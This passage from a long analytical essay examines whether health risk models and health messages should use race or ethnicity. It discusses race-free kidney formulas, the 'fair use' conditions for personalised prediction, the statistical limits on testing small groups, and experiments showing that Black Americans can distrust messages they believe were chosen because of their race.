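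Replacement is probably the strongest version of the position because it keeps the useful information and drops the label, but it takes more work. Respondents told Jain and colleagues that data on patients' social conditions are often missing or incomplete and may be hard to use in an emergency.

The strictest version of this position would forbid any classification by race. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, opposed a federal kidney transplant rule, saying it "treats race as a substitute for medical judgment", according to Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices*. Under a later federal rule, quoted by The Federalist (2026), transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race".

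These versions lead to different conclusions about the waiting-time repair, which was open only to Black patients. People who object to race in formulas can support it because it undoes harm that such a formula caused. A strict ban would rule it out and leave patients like Denise with the delay. Offering the extra time to anyone whose result a hospital had multiplied might avoid this problem, since it would reach nearly the same people without naming a race. Forbidding even the collection of racial data would create a worse problem, because Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the bias in their hospital's program without that data.

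All three versions allow the app to send Elena a reminder in Spanish if she asks for one, because language is not race. The strict version would not let the app send her a message about family just because she is Hispanic.

### The problem of proxies

One objection to taking race out of a model is that proxies such as postcodes remain. Kusner and colleagues call this policy "fairness through unawareness" and show how it can fail. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. Adding race to a simple linear model removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

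Leaving race out of a model can make health advice less equal. Suppose a model uses doctor's visits to estimate how ill people are. Two women are equally ill, but the White woman sees a doctor six times a year and the Black woman only four, because her clinic is hard to reach. If this is typical, a model that leaves out race will tend to underestimate illness in Black patients. With race included, it could learn that four visits by a Black patient indicate the same level of illness as six by a White patient.

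Supporters can reply that visits were a bad measure, and that the model should use blood tests or symptoms instead. A variable is not unfair just because it is more common in one group. High blood pressure is somewhat correlated with race, but it matters for anyone who has it. This is a good reply, but it means deleting the race column is not enough. Developers also have to justify every remaining input and check that it means the same thing in each group. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removal alone is insufficient, because models still learn from biased historical data.

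Making a model counterfactually fair, rather than only leaving out race and sex, can make it less accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the grades of American law students, leaving out race and sex raised the typical error from 0.873 to 0.894, and the model was still unfair by their test. Their two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5–6% higher than the model that used all the data, including race and sex.

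### When a race-free formula is wrong

A small loss of accuracy from leaving out race may be acceptable in law school admissions, but in medicine it can hurt the people the change is supposed to help. One professional organisation told Jain and colleagues that estimates of kidney function without race were consistently too low for African American patients, which could lead to needless diagnoses or premature dialysis. Another warned that if risk models leave out race, surgeons who treat many minority patients may look worse than they are, and some may turn such patients away.

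Vyas and colleagues answer that, while the cause of the difference in creatinine is uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice that may reduce inequity. This is reasonable for a transplant list, where a low estimate helps the patient, but less convincing for prescriptions. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a doctor who sees a low estimate may reduce a dose or avoid a drug. The same low estimate could get Denise a transplant sooner but also a lower dose of a drug she needs. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations now want race-free estimates used for medication decisions too.

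Supporters of removing race have to show, for each formula, that it works about as well for each group without race, or that the new errors do less harm than the old ones. The birth calculator meets this standard most easily, because its developers found a medical fact that could replace race. Where nobody has found one, a formula without race may miss a real difference in risk, and patients with different needs would get the same advice.

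## The case for using group membership only when every group gains

A third position would let a health model use a group attribute such as race only if the model works at least as well for every group with the attribute as without it. To test this, developers train one version with the attribute and one without, then compare how well they work for each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, call this condition fair use. The name comes from copyright law, where fair use lets someone use a work without the owner's permission. Here the patient owns the data, and a developer who uses it owes the patient a better prediction in return.

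People who hold this view don't object in principle to a formula that includes race. But they don't think an average improvement is enough to justify using one, because the average can improve even when a group does worse.

### What fair use requires

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether Elena Yoder has undiagnosed diabetes. It uses her medical data, $x$, and the group she reports, such as Hispanic women. Let $y$ be the true answer. If people in group $g$ report that they belong to group $g'$, the share of them who get a wrong answer is

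$$R_g(h_{g'}) = \Pr[h(x, g') \neq y \mid \text{group} = g].$$

This is the group risk, which here means the risk of a wrong prediction and not the risk of disease. The generic model, $h_0$, does not use the group at all. The gain from personalisation is the drop in a group's error rate when its members report truthfully:

$$\Delta_g = R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g).$$

Fair use requires that, for every group $g$ and every other group $g'$,

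$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}).$$

Rationality means that no group does worse with the personalised model than with the generic one. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better by reporting another identity. Suppose the generic model is wrong for 20% of Hispanic women and the personalised model is wrong for 17%. The personalised model meets the rationality condition for this group because its error rate is 3 percentage points lower. But if only 15% of these women would get a wrong answer when reporting that they were White, the model is not envy-free.

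Suriyakumar and colleagues show that these conditions give people a reason to tell the truth. When the app asks Elena's ethnicity, she can answer truthfully, answer falsely, or leave the question blank and get the generic prediction. Rationality makes answering truthfully at least as good as leaving the question blank, and envy-freeness makes it at least as good as answering falsely. She may still prefer not to answer, for example because she doesn't trust the insurer with the information.

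The argument assumes that people want accurate predictions, which isn't always true. Denise Carter, whose kidneys are failing, would reach the transplant list sooner with a low estimate of her kidney function, whether or not it was accurate. Meeting the two conditions also doesn't make up for predicting a badly chosen outcome. A model that predicts costs, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, could meet both and still underestimate Black patients' need for care. And because the conditions concern group averages, a model can meet them and still give Elena a worse prediction.

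Fair use does not require equal accuracy across groups. Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) defend this choice in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*. They think equal accuracy is a suitable aim in lending and hiring, but in medicine a developer could achieve it by making the model worse for the groups it serves well, without helping any other group.

### How a better model can fail a group

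Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with 101 imaginary people, divided by age and sex. In the version below, the model has to predict who has a disease from age and sex alone.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
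| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model cannot tell these people apart, so it predicts that everyone is healthy, the slightly more common outcome, and makes 50 errors. The personalised model makes 24 errors, but all of them are among young women, for whom the generic model makes none.

This happens because the personalised model has one adjustment for age and one for sex. Suppose it starts everyone at −1, adds 2 for being young and 2 for being a woman, and predicts disease for any score above zero:

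$$\text{score} = -1 + 2 \times \text{young} + 2 \times \text{woman}.$$

Older men score −1, while young men and older women score 1, so the model is right about all three groups. Young women score 3, the highest score, although none of them is ill. Changing the numbers would not fix this without making the model wrong about another group. The starting score must be below zero for the model to be right about older men, and each adjustment must outweigh that score for it to be right about young men and older women. The two adjustments together then outweigh it too, so the model has to predict disease for young women.

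A model of this kind can predict correctly for any three of the groups, but not for all four. Training minimises total errors, so the model gets the smallest group, young women, wrong. A young woman could get a correct prediction by claiming to be an older man, so the model breaks both fair use conditions. Subtracting 4 for people who are both young and female would lower their score to −1 and remove every error.

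Adjustments for group membership can also fail because they typically raise or lower the score of everyone in a group by the same amount. This doesn't let a medical fact count for more in one group than in another. The number of doctor's visits, for example, should count differently when one group finds it harder to see a doctor.

Developers can also favour one group when they choose between models. In another of the paper's invented examples, a model can use only one of two variables, such as the results of two medical tests. One would cut total errors from 40 to 25, but only group B would benefit. The other would cut them to 30, and only group A would benefit. A developer who looks only at the total will choose the variable that helps group B, and people in group A will have reported their membership without benefiting from it.

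### Six sets of patients

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on six clinical datasets to see how often this happens with real patients. They grouped patients by age and either sex or HIV status, but never by race, and held out a fifth of the patients for testing.

One of the models screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. Adding age and sex cut its error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell by 11.3 percentage points for women under 30, but rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and by 2.6 points for women over 60. These increases amount to about one extra error among 49 young men and three among 123 older women, so they could easily be due to chance.

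The results on test patients were less encouraging. With one adjustment per attribute, the usual design, personalisation lowered the overall error rate in only one of the six datasets, by 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also tried a separate model for each group and a separate adjustment for each combination of attributes, which would fix the problem in the example of the 101 people. The table shows the gains in percentage points, with a minus sign where errors increased.

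| Prediction | Patients | Adjustment per combination: overall | Worst-off group | Separate models: overall | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | −0.7 | −7.8 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
| Death after heart failure with shock, first database | 1,341 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Death after heart failure with shock, second database | 5,289 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −9.9 | 2.6 | −8.4 |
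| Death in hospital after intensive care | over 21,000 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Death in intensive care, by age and HIV status | 7,797 | 0.0 | −12.2 | 0.4 | −23.3 |

Separate models for each group did better overall in five of the six datasets, but at least one group still lost accuracy in five of the six. A separate model can fit its group more closely, but it has fewer patients to learn from, which is probably a serious problem for small groups such as people with HIV.

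It is harder to say how many of these losses are real. The proper test for harm starts from the assumption that a group does no worse with the personalised model, then looks for evidence against it:

$$H_0: \Delta_g \ge 0 \qquad H_A: \Delta_g < 0.$$

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe this test in words but print the inequalities reversed, which would make it a test for benefit. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which Ustun also co-wrote, prints them correctly. The misprint may be harmless, but the first paper's counts of harmed groups have other problems. For the usual design, its text reports significant harm to at least one group in four of the six datasets, but its table shows five. In one case the table lists all six groups as harmed on a measure of how well the model ranks patients, although even the worst-off group improved. The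 sizes of the gains and losses are therefore better evidence than the counts.

### Race and sex in a kidney model

The same paper has one case that involves race. It covers 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury (1,722 according to an appendix) who were on a machine that cleans the blood continuously. About half of them died. The model predicted who would die from 78 facts about each patient, including laboratory results. The researchers added sex and race, with one adjustment for each category, and compared this version with a generic model. They also trained a separate model for each of the six groups. The paper's text gives different figures in places, so the figures below come from its table.

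| Group | Error rate with sex and race | Gain over generic model (points) | Gain from a separate model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 21.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Women of other races | 20.4% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 21.9% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | −1.9 | 1.3 |
| All patients | 27.1% | 1.4 | – |

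Adding sex and race improved the result in the bottom row, but White men gained the most, and Black men and men of other races would have done better if the model had not used these attributes. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that men of other races could have lowered their error rate by 5.6 points by reporting any race but their own. They conclude that a model should include race only when there is evidence of a gain. They also warn that race can stand in for social causes of illness and draw attention away from them. Like Vyas and colleagues, they would keep recording race to check how well a model works for each group.

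The figures for Black women show a weakness in fair use. The personalised model was wrong about them more than half the time, but it met the rationality condition because the generic model was even worse. A separate model cut their error rate from about 59% to about 26%. Paes and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with a generic model cannot detect a group that both models serve badly, and they recommend using it alongside other measures of fairness. A hospital should at least check each group's error rates before it accepts a model that has passed this comparison.

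### What to do about a group that loses

The simplest remedy is to use the generic prediction for any group that does worse with the personalised one. In the kidney example, this would remove the losses for Black men and men of other races without making anyone else worse off. But the hospital would still need to know a man's race to decide which prediction to use.

Separate models can produce larger gains, but not for every group. White men gained 8.1 points from the shared model and only 3.7 from their own. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore suggest giving each group whichever of the three models works best for it. A hospital that did this would have to confirm the gains on new patients, because choosing the best of three results tends to favour those that were high by chance. It would also use race much more than a formula with a single multiplier does, and people who want the same advice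 on the same medical facts are unlikely to accept that.

Another remedy is to stop asking for the attribute where it brings no clear gain, especially if it is sensitive, as HIV status is, or expensive to find out. Fair use allows an attribute that makes no difference to anyone, but there is little reason to collect one. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the kidney model could stop using race for men and become more accurate overall. Their table makes this doubtful. White men would lose 8.1 points, while Black men would gain 2.7 and men of other races 1.9, so overall accuracy would improve only if White men were less than about a quarter of the men.

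### Letting people opt in

Joren and colleagues would let patients decide whether to give personal information. In the systems they propose, patients who decline get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those of a generic model. Giving the information can be expected to make a patient's prediction more accurate, and the system leaves out questions that would bring no improvement. It shows patients the expected gain in accuracy before they answer, so they can weigh it against drawbacks such as the loss of privacy.

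Joren and colleagues apply this to the same 101 people, with young and old swapped. The women who would get wrong predictions from the personalised model leave the questions blank, and the two groups that benefit answer them. Total errors fall from 24 to zero.

The order of the questions matters. One of their models predicts deaths in intensive care using age and HIV status. A system that lists every option at once might show patients with HIV that reporting their HIV status alone would cut errors by 3.7 points, and reporting it with an age over 30 would cut them by 16.7. A patient might wrongly conclude that reporting age cuts errors by a further 13 points, but the 3.7 is an average over patients of all ages. A system that asks one question at a time can give the right figure: 21.5 points for patients with HIV who are over 30, and zero for younger ones, whom it need not ask.

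The researchers tested these systems on six clinical datasets, two of which included race. One of those covered 1,341 patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood. A conventional model that used age, sex and race was wrong for 21.4% of them. A simple system that let people choose between this model and a generic one was wrong for 21.6%. The error rate fell to 10.2% only when the system could also draw on many other models, including some trained on a single group. The improvement therefore came mostly from having more models rather than from the right to opt out. In the other dataset with race, the same approach lowered the error rate from 19.4% to 15.7%, but one group still did 1.6 points worse than with the generic model.

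No patients made these choices. Joren and colleagues assumed that people would answer whenever doing so improved their prediction, and left for later research whether patients understand the gains and choose accordingly. Opting out also creates a problem for developers, because the people who decline will be missing from the data used to update the model.

A system that guesses a missing attribute undermines the choice to withhold it. Even if the guess is correct, people are given predictions from a personalised model that may be worse for them. If it is wrong, they get predictions meant for another group, which in the dataset of 1,341 patients could raise a group's error rate by as much as 4.6 points. If Elena left the ethnicity question blank, an app that guessed from her surname would probably treat her as White without her knowing.

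### Groups too small to test

Fair use is hard to verify because it must hold for every group, including small ones. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so $k$ attributes produce $2^k$ groups. The number of comparisons rises even faster. With six groups, an analyst needs 6 comparisons with the generic model and 30 between one group's predictions and another's. At the 10% significance level that Suriyakumar and colleagues used, 36 tests could produce three or four false alarms unless the analyst corrected for multiple testing.

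Chance can also make a harmful model look helpful. In one of their invented examples, personalisation prevents 5 errors among the 125 members of a group in the training data, but causes 10 extra errors for every 250 members of that group in the whole population.

Paes and colleagues worked out how far such testing can go. They measure a model by the gain of its worst-off group,

$$\gamma = \min_g \, [R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g)],$$

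and ask whether any test could distinguish a model that harms some group from one that gives every group a worthwhile gain. With 19 yes-or-no attributes, they prove that no test can do this reliably, even with data on all 8 billion people in the world. There would be 524,288 groups with about 15,000 people in each. Their rule of thumb is that each group should contain more people than there are groups.

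Few health apps use 19 group attributes, but the limits matter with far fewer. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, give a formula for the smallest workable group. Let $\epsilon$ be the gain that every group should get, and $v$ the highest acceptable chance that the test gives the wrong answer. A coin toss would be wrong half the time. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, each group needs at least

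$$m = \frac{\ln\left[1 + 2^k (2-4v)^2\right]}{\ln(1+\epsilon^2)}$$

people. Suppose Elena's insurer wants to check a model that uses two attributes, whether a member prefers Spanish and whether she lives in a poor area. It will accept a test that is wrong a quarter of the time. To check for a gain of 5 percentage points, it needs about 645 people in each of the four groups. For a gain of 1 point, it needs about 16,100 in each, or more than 64,000 in all. A third attribute would raise the total to about 176,000.

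These figures assume the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Two models trained on the same patients usually agree about most of them. If the models differ in this way for only one person in ten, the insurer needs about a tenth as many people, which is still more than 1,600 in each group to check for a gain of 1 point.

Cornelis and colleagues tried their method on intensive care records, using age and race to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The error rate fell by 0.6 points for older White patients and 0.4 for younger ones. It rose by 0.3 points for older patients who were not White and by 2.2 points for younger ones, who made up only 696 of the 13,337 people in the test data. The researchers calculated that any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points could be wrong at least 40% of the time. They think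 a developer would probably keep the generic model.

The result changed when the model predicted the length of the stay itself. Every group gained, the largest gains went to patients who were not White, and the calculation no longer ruled out a reliable test. But the smallest gain only just passed the researchers' threshold. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't capture how far off a prediction was, so developers who want to check fair use may do better to predict a quantity where they can.

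The method also casts doubt on some of the earlier results. Cornelis and colleagues used another sample from the heart disease data that Suriyakumar and colleagues had studied, again with groups defined by age and sex. They found that a test could be wrong less than a quarter of the time only if the gain was at least about 11.6 points. The worst heart disease losses in the table of six datasets were smaller, at 9.9 and 8.4 points.

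When the data cannot show whether a group gains, someone must decide whether developers have to prove a gain before using an attribute or critics have to prove harm to stop them. Requiring proof of a gain will usually leave small groups, such as Native American patients, with the generic model, which may fit them badly because it was trained mostly on data from other people. But developers could keep using race in models that may be hurting these same patients if critics had to prove harm. Requiring proof of a gain seems safer for race, since a developer who drops it can still look for medical facts to replace it. Small groups would remain at a disadvantage until someone collected more data on them.

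## Do messages aimed at a racial or ethnic group help or put people off?

Health messages are easier to test than risk formulas because researchers can show each half of a group a different version and compare how people respond. On average, messages written to fit an ethnic group's culture persuade people slightly better than general ones. But in several experiments, Black Americans paid less attention to health information, or trusted its source less, when they thought they had received it because of their race.

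### The average effect

Huang and Shen (2016), in *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*, pooled 58 comparisons from 36 articles with 30,006 participants. The correlation between cultural tailoring and persuasion was 0.12, which is small. If half of all the people in a trial were persuaded, this correlation would mean that the tailored message persuaded about 56% of those who saw it and the other message persuaded about 44%. Messages that drew on a group's values, norms and religious beliefs were significantly more persuasive than those that changed only surface features, as the theory of deep structure predicts.

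More recent research measures what people did as well as what they thought. *Advancing Mammographic Screening Among Underserved Groups* (2025) found that culturally sensitive interventions nearly doubled the odds that a woman would have a mammogram (odds ratio 1.98). If 40 of every 100 women would have had one anyway, about 57 would with the intervention, though the margin of error is wide, from 44 to 69. The same review found no statistically significant effect for printed materials, smartphone-based interventions or interventions adapted only in language, and these three are the closest to what an app can send.

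Diabetes programmes have also improved people's health. According to *Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 1,495 participants from ethnic minorities compared culturally tailored diabetes education with standard care. After six months, the tailored education had lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.41 percentage points more than standard care had. But these were whole courses, and programmes of this kind often use teachers from the community, so a good general course might have achieved some of the same improvement.

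The evidence on apps and websites is less encouraging. Balci, Spanhel and colleagues (2022) searched 9,438 records and found only 13 randomised trials of culturally adapted digital programmes for healthy living. They concluded that adapting such programmes "might not be worth the effort".

These averages also mix different methods. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* (2024) reviewed 63 studies, of which 86% described their method as cultural tailoring. Only 25% relied solely on fitting messages to individuals, and another 31% combined this with targeting, which means sending one message to a whole group. Most of this research therefore tested targeting at least partly. *Cultural sensitivity and cultural tailoring* (2024) also questions how well such studies can show that the tailoring caused the results.

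### When people suspect that race is the reason

In 2018, Black viewers accused Netflix of using their race to choose the images it showed them. The service had advertised films to them with images of Black actors who had only small parts. Netflix replied that it had no data on viewers' race and used their viewing history. Derricks and Earl's 2019 manuscript, *Too Close for Comfort*, gives this as an example of personalisation that offended people because of why they thought it was done.

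Their explanation is social identity threat, which people experience when they think others may stereotype them or treat them unfairly because of their group. A Black patient who receives a leaflet about HIV may wonder why the clinic chose it. If the patient thinks race was the reason, the leaflet can feel like a judgement about how Black people behave. The patient may then stop reading or trust the clinic less. White patients have less reason to see the leaflet this way, because they have seldom faced such judgements about their race.

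To test this, Derricks and Earl recruited 157 Black and 186 White Americans online and gave them information about HIV or flu. Some participants first reported their race, sex, age and social status, then read that the researchers had used these details to select the information. The others read that a computer had selected it at random, and gave their details at the end. The researchers actually assigned the information at random in both groups, and it did not mention race.

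Black participants rated their own attention at 7.95 out of 9 if they thought the researchers had used their details, compared with 8.34 if they thought the choice was random. They also rated the researchers lower on questions about honesty and trust, at 7.00 compared with 7.60. White participants' ratings hardly differed. The gaps among Black participants are about 0.3 standard deviations for attention and 0.4 for trust. (The manuscript gives 0.22 and 0.27, apparently because it included White participants in the calculation.) The effects are modest, and most people still said they had paid close attention.

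Derricks and Earl then varied what they told people. The table gives Black participants' average ratings, with the targeted group first and the comparison group second.

| What the targeted group experienced | Black participants | Attention | Rating of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read that the researchers had used their details to select the information | 157 | 7.95 / 8.34 | 7.00 / 7.60 |
| Gave their details, then read that a brochure had been "selected for you" | 202 | 8.23 / 8.37 | 7.10 / 7.58 |
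| Gave their details, then got a brochure with no mention of selection | 251 | 8.45 / 8.21 | 7.52 / 7.51 |
| Read that the researchers had used their details, in a repeat of the first experiment | 200 | 7.82 / 8.26 | 7.48 / 7.63 |

The third row suggests that asking about race does no harm by itself. Both Black and White participants paid slightly more attention when they gave their details first. People seem to be put off when they think someone has used their race to choose the message. But this conclusion depends on comparing separate experiments, so differences between the samples could also have contributed.

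The difference in attention in the second row and the difference in trust in the fourth could easily be due to chance. Several of the tests for whether Black and White participants reacted differently were also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The pattern is plausible, but no single experiment firmly establishes it.

One result fits the explanation less well. Among Black participants in the first experiment who thought the researchers had selected information for them, 36% named race as a reason when the information was about HIV and 5% when it was about flu. Yet the effect on attention or trust did not differ significantly between the two topics. Derricks and Earl suggest that people may hesitate to mention race when discrimination is hard to prove, or that being selected by race feels unfair whatever the topic.

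They published two experiments in 2023, which Derricks describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One, with 200 Black and 201 White adults, appears to be the experiment in the last row of the table. The other was new and included 381 Black adults. Half thought they had received an HIV message because of their demographic details, and their message discussed the high rate of HIV among Black Americans. The rest read about HIV in America, with no mention of race. The first group worried more about being judged, paid less attention, trusted the provider less and were less motivated to protect themselves from HIV. But the two groups differed in both the stated reason and the message, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

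Messages that seem to target people for their weight can also put them off. In an earlier study, Derricks and Earl found that heavier adults who thought they had received information about obesity because of their weight felt less able to eat well and exercise, and intended to do less of both.

### Who decides what is relevant

Kreuter and colleagues argue that people pay more attention to relevant information. Derricks and Earl think a more relevant message can still put people off, depending on who decided that it was relevant. In their last experiment, they asked participants to what extent they had received the information because it was relevant to them, and to what extent because the research team thought it was.

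People who considered the information relevant to themselves tended to rate the researchers more highly (correlation 0.28) and have stronger intentions to follow the advice (0.36). They were also more likely to ask for a discount coupon for condoms or hand sanitiser, or for directions to a place offering an HIV test or flu jab (0.25). People who thought the research team had considered the information relevant to them were more likely to feel unfairly judged, and those who felt judged tended to pay less attention and have less trust. But among people who felt judged to the same degree, those who thought the team had considered the information relevant to them tended to rate the team more highly. This suggests that people don't mind someone else choosing information for them as long as they don't feel stereotyped.

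These findings are less reliable than the main comparisons because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. People who already wanted a flu jab would probably both call the information relevant and ask where to get one.

Health workers may not notice that targeted messages can make patients distrustful. Derricks and Earl surveyed 79 medical practitioners, who mostly expected patients to welcome targeted brochures. Their average agreement that targeting makes patients distrustful was only 2.60 on a scale of 1 to 7. Two-thirds said they would choose information using visible characteristics such as race, sex, weight or age.

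It is less clear how people react when software chooses the message. Derricks's *Curriculum vitae* (2025) lists a paper in preparation on how Black Americans respond when an algorithm, rather than a person, recommends a targeted message. The reaction to Netflix suggests that people can suspect software of stereotyping too, though they might also see an algorithm as impartial.

### What the message tells people about their group

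Public health campaigns often tell a group that a disease is more common among its members than among White people. *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* (Peinado, Treiman and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 experiments on ways to present such differences. Comparisons between Black and White Americans generally did not make Black readers feel more at risk. In one set of experiments on sexually transmitted diseases and cancer, these comparisons made the group at lower risk feel safer.

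Such comparisons may even discourage people from acting. In another experiment, some participants saw public service adverts comparing the risk of heart disease in Black and White Americans, while others saw adverts about topics such as forest fires or seat belts. The first group was then less persistent in filling in a health assessment form, and the effect was strongest among Black participants. Only the comparison adverts were about heart disease, so the topic itself may have put some people off.

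When researchers tested messages about gonorrhoea, Black participants were most encouraged by the news that rates had fallen among Black Americans. People most wanted a test after seeing a message that the disease affected Black people at a high rate, without a comparison with anyone else. If Elena Yoder's app includes a figure about Hispanic Americans and bowel cancer, it would probably work better without the figure for White Americans.

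A message can also respond to a concern that many people in a group have. Dhanani and Franz (2022), in *An experimental study of the effects of messaging strategies on vaccine acceptance*, tested three messages about COVID-19 vaccines on 739 Black, White and Hispanic Americans. One acknowledged that medical researchers had treated Black Americans unethically and described the safeguards that now protect patients. Black participants who read it were significantly less hesitant about the vaccine than those in a control group. Neither general safety information nor a message that vaccination would reduce racial inequality had this effect. None of the messages made a significant difference among White or Hispanic participants.

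This shows that a message can mention race, and even past racism, without putting Black readers off. Unlike the HIV messages, it blames medical researchers and gives a reason to trust them now. The study measured what people said about vaccination, not whether they got vaccinated. It also presented the acknowledgement and the safeguards together, so it is hard to say which helped.

Trials in other groups have found small benefits. Zhou, Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Message Design Strategies for Empowerment and Resistance to Racialized Marketing*, studied 767 Mexican American women aged 18 to 29. Each saw one message about sugary drinks and how companies market them to ethnic groups. An infographic tailored to Mexican American culture increased the women's sense that they could change things in their community, by 0.19 standard deviations. A standard infographic produced no significant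 change. A culturally tailored comic book did not increase this sense overall, but it strengthened the belief that collective action works.

One version produced a significant change and the other didn't, but the difference between them may be due to chance, so this result doesn't prove that the first was better. The study also didn't test whether the women would drink less soda.

Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026), in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, tested video adverts for an online nutrition programme on 230 Somali American adolescents in Minnesota. The researchers made the videos with ChatGPT and the video editor CapCut, and Somali American students and teenagers helped choose the characters' voices, clothes and skin tones. Compared with typical adverts, the tailored ones scored 0.69 points higher for liking on a nine-point scale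 and 0.38 points higher for intention to use the programme on a seven-point scale, though the difference in intention was only just significant. The adolescents also found the tailored adverts more relevant but, contrary to the elaboration likelihood model, did not list more thoughts about them.

The work took two months and cost little, so expense may no longer be much of an obstacle to cultural tailoring. But the tailored adverts also gave evidence for their claims, while the typical ones imitated the exaggerated claims that teenagers see online. Teenagers of any background might therefore have preferred the tailored adverts.

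### Different responses within a group

Even a message that works well on average can suit some members of a group better than others, partly because people with the same ethnic label differ in how much it matters to them. Simenec and colleagues found that the tailored adverts raised intentions more among adolescents who identified more strongly as Somali. However, the average score for Somali identity was 3.84 out of 4, so the result depends on small differences among people who nearly all identified strongly.

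Derricks and Earl cite a breast cancer trial by Kreuter and others with a similar result. African American women with high racial pride were more likely to plan a mammogram if their pamphlet appealed to values such as racial pride and religion as well as covering their own health behaviour.

*Results of an African American-targeted norm-based colorectal cancer screening intervention* (2022) describes a trial that offered 205 African Americans a home test kit for bowel cancer screening. Some participants saw an animated video describing what other people did about screening, what other people approved of, or both. The researchers expected these messages to work best for people with a strong racial identity, but the messages had more effect on people with a weaker one.

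A smaller study found that the best message depended on how central race was to people's self-image. Lucas, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Targeting and tailoring message-framing*, recruited 132 African Americans overdue for bowel cancer screening. Some learned what they could gain from screening and others what they could lose by skipping it. For participants with a weaker racial identity, the message about gains did more to strengthen the belief that others would want them to get screened, while the message about losses did more for those with a stronger racial identity. These differences were clearest when participants also saw a self-help message aimed at African Americans.

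The studies used different messages and measured identity differently, which may explain some of the conflict between their results. Strong identity might also make people both more interested in a message about their group and quicker to notice a stereotype in it, but none of the studies tested this. Even a developer who knows how strongly someone identifies with a group cannot yet predict whether a targeted message will help, and an app that has only Elena's recorded ethnicity has even less information.

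### From reading a message to getting a test

People may not read a health message, may read it without changing their plans, or may plan to get a test and never go. Most experiments on racially targeted messages measure only attention or intentions, because these are easy to ask about in an online survey.

The home-test trial came closer to measuring behaviour. Of its 205 participants, 111 (54%) asked for a kit. This figure covers all four versions, including one without the messages about what others did or approved of, so it does not show how many people the targeted messages persuaded.

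Derricks and Earl also recorded who asked for a coupon or for directions to a clinic. They report that people who felt judged paid less attention, people who paid less attention had weaker intentions, and people with weaker intentions were less likely to ask. But each link is a correlation, and the manuscript's main text does not compare how many people asked in the targeted and comparison groups. Targeting may therefore have made Black participants a little less attentive without stopping any of them from seeking care.

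The best evidence that cultural tailoring changes behaviour comes from mammography, but it covers several kinds of intervention, so it does not show that changing the text of a reminder would bring more women to the clinic. An insurer would have to test this by counting completed screenings, since a reminder that people like may not get them to take a test.

### What makes a targeted message acceptable

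How people react to a message probably depends most on the reason they see for receiving it. If an app told Elena it had chosen a reminder "because you are Hispanic", she might ask what assumptions about Hispanic people were behind the choice. If the reason shown were "You are due for a test, and you asked for messages in Spanish", she could check it and correct any mistake.

Using ethnicity to choose messages without telling people would be unfair to those who would object if they knew, and people might guess anyway. Derricks and Earl found that even the words "selected for you" led more Black participants to think that something about them had determined the choice. If developers would be embarrassed to explain why their app sent a message, they should find a better reason for sending it or send a different one.

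Messages seem to help when they address people's actual concerns or draw on their values, and seem more likely to backfire when they compare the group with White people. Pictures may matter less than what the message says. Derricks and Earl tested an HIV brochure with mostly Black and Latino people on the cover against one with a coloured swirl, and found no clear difference in attention or trust.

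The sender can matter too. Derricks and Earl cite earlier research showing that people are generally more persuaded by a member of their own group, especially when the topic is unrelated to the group. So a Hispanic doctor might be a good person to remind Elena about a test that everyone her age needs. But a message that stereotypes her would probably still put her off, even if it came from a Hispanic doctor.

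Letting people choose the messages they get is the most promising feature and the least tested. People responded better to information they considered relevant, and an app could provide more of it by letting them pick the topic, language and style. Elena could ask for the version about family if she wanted it, and the app would not have to guess what her ethnicity means to her. No randomised trial has yet shown that offering this choice increases screening.

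## Does race or neighbourhood improve the recommendation itself?

Most studies of models that predict disease find that including race makes the estimates more accurate for some groups. But the advice often stays the same, and people whose advice does change may benefit little. The main exception is care that is in short supply.

### From a risk score to advice

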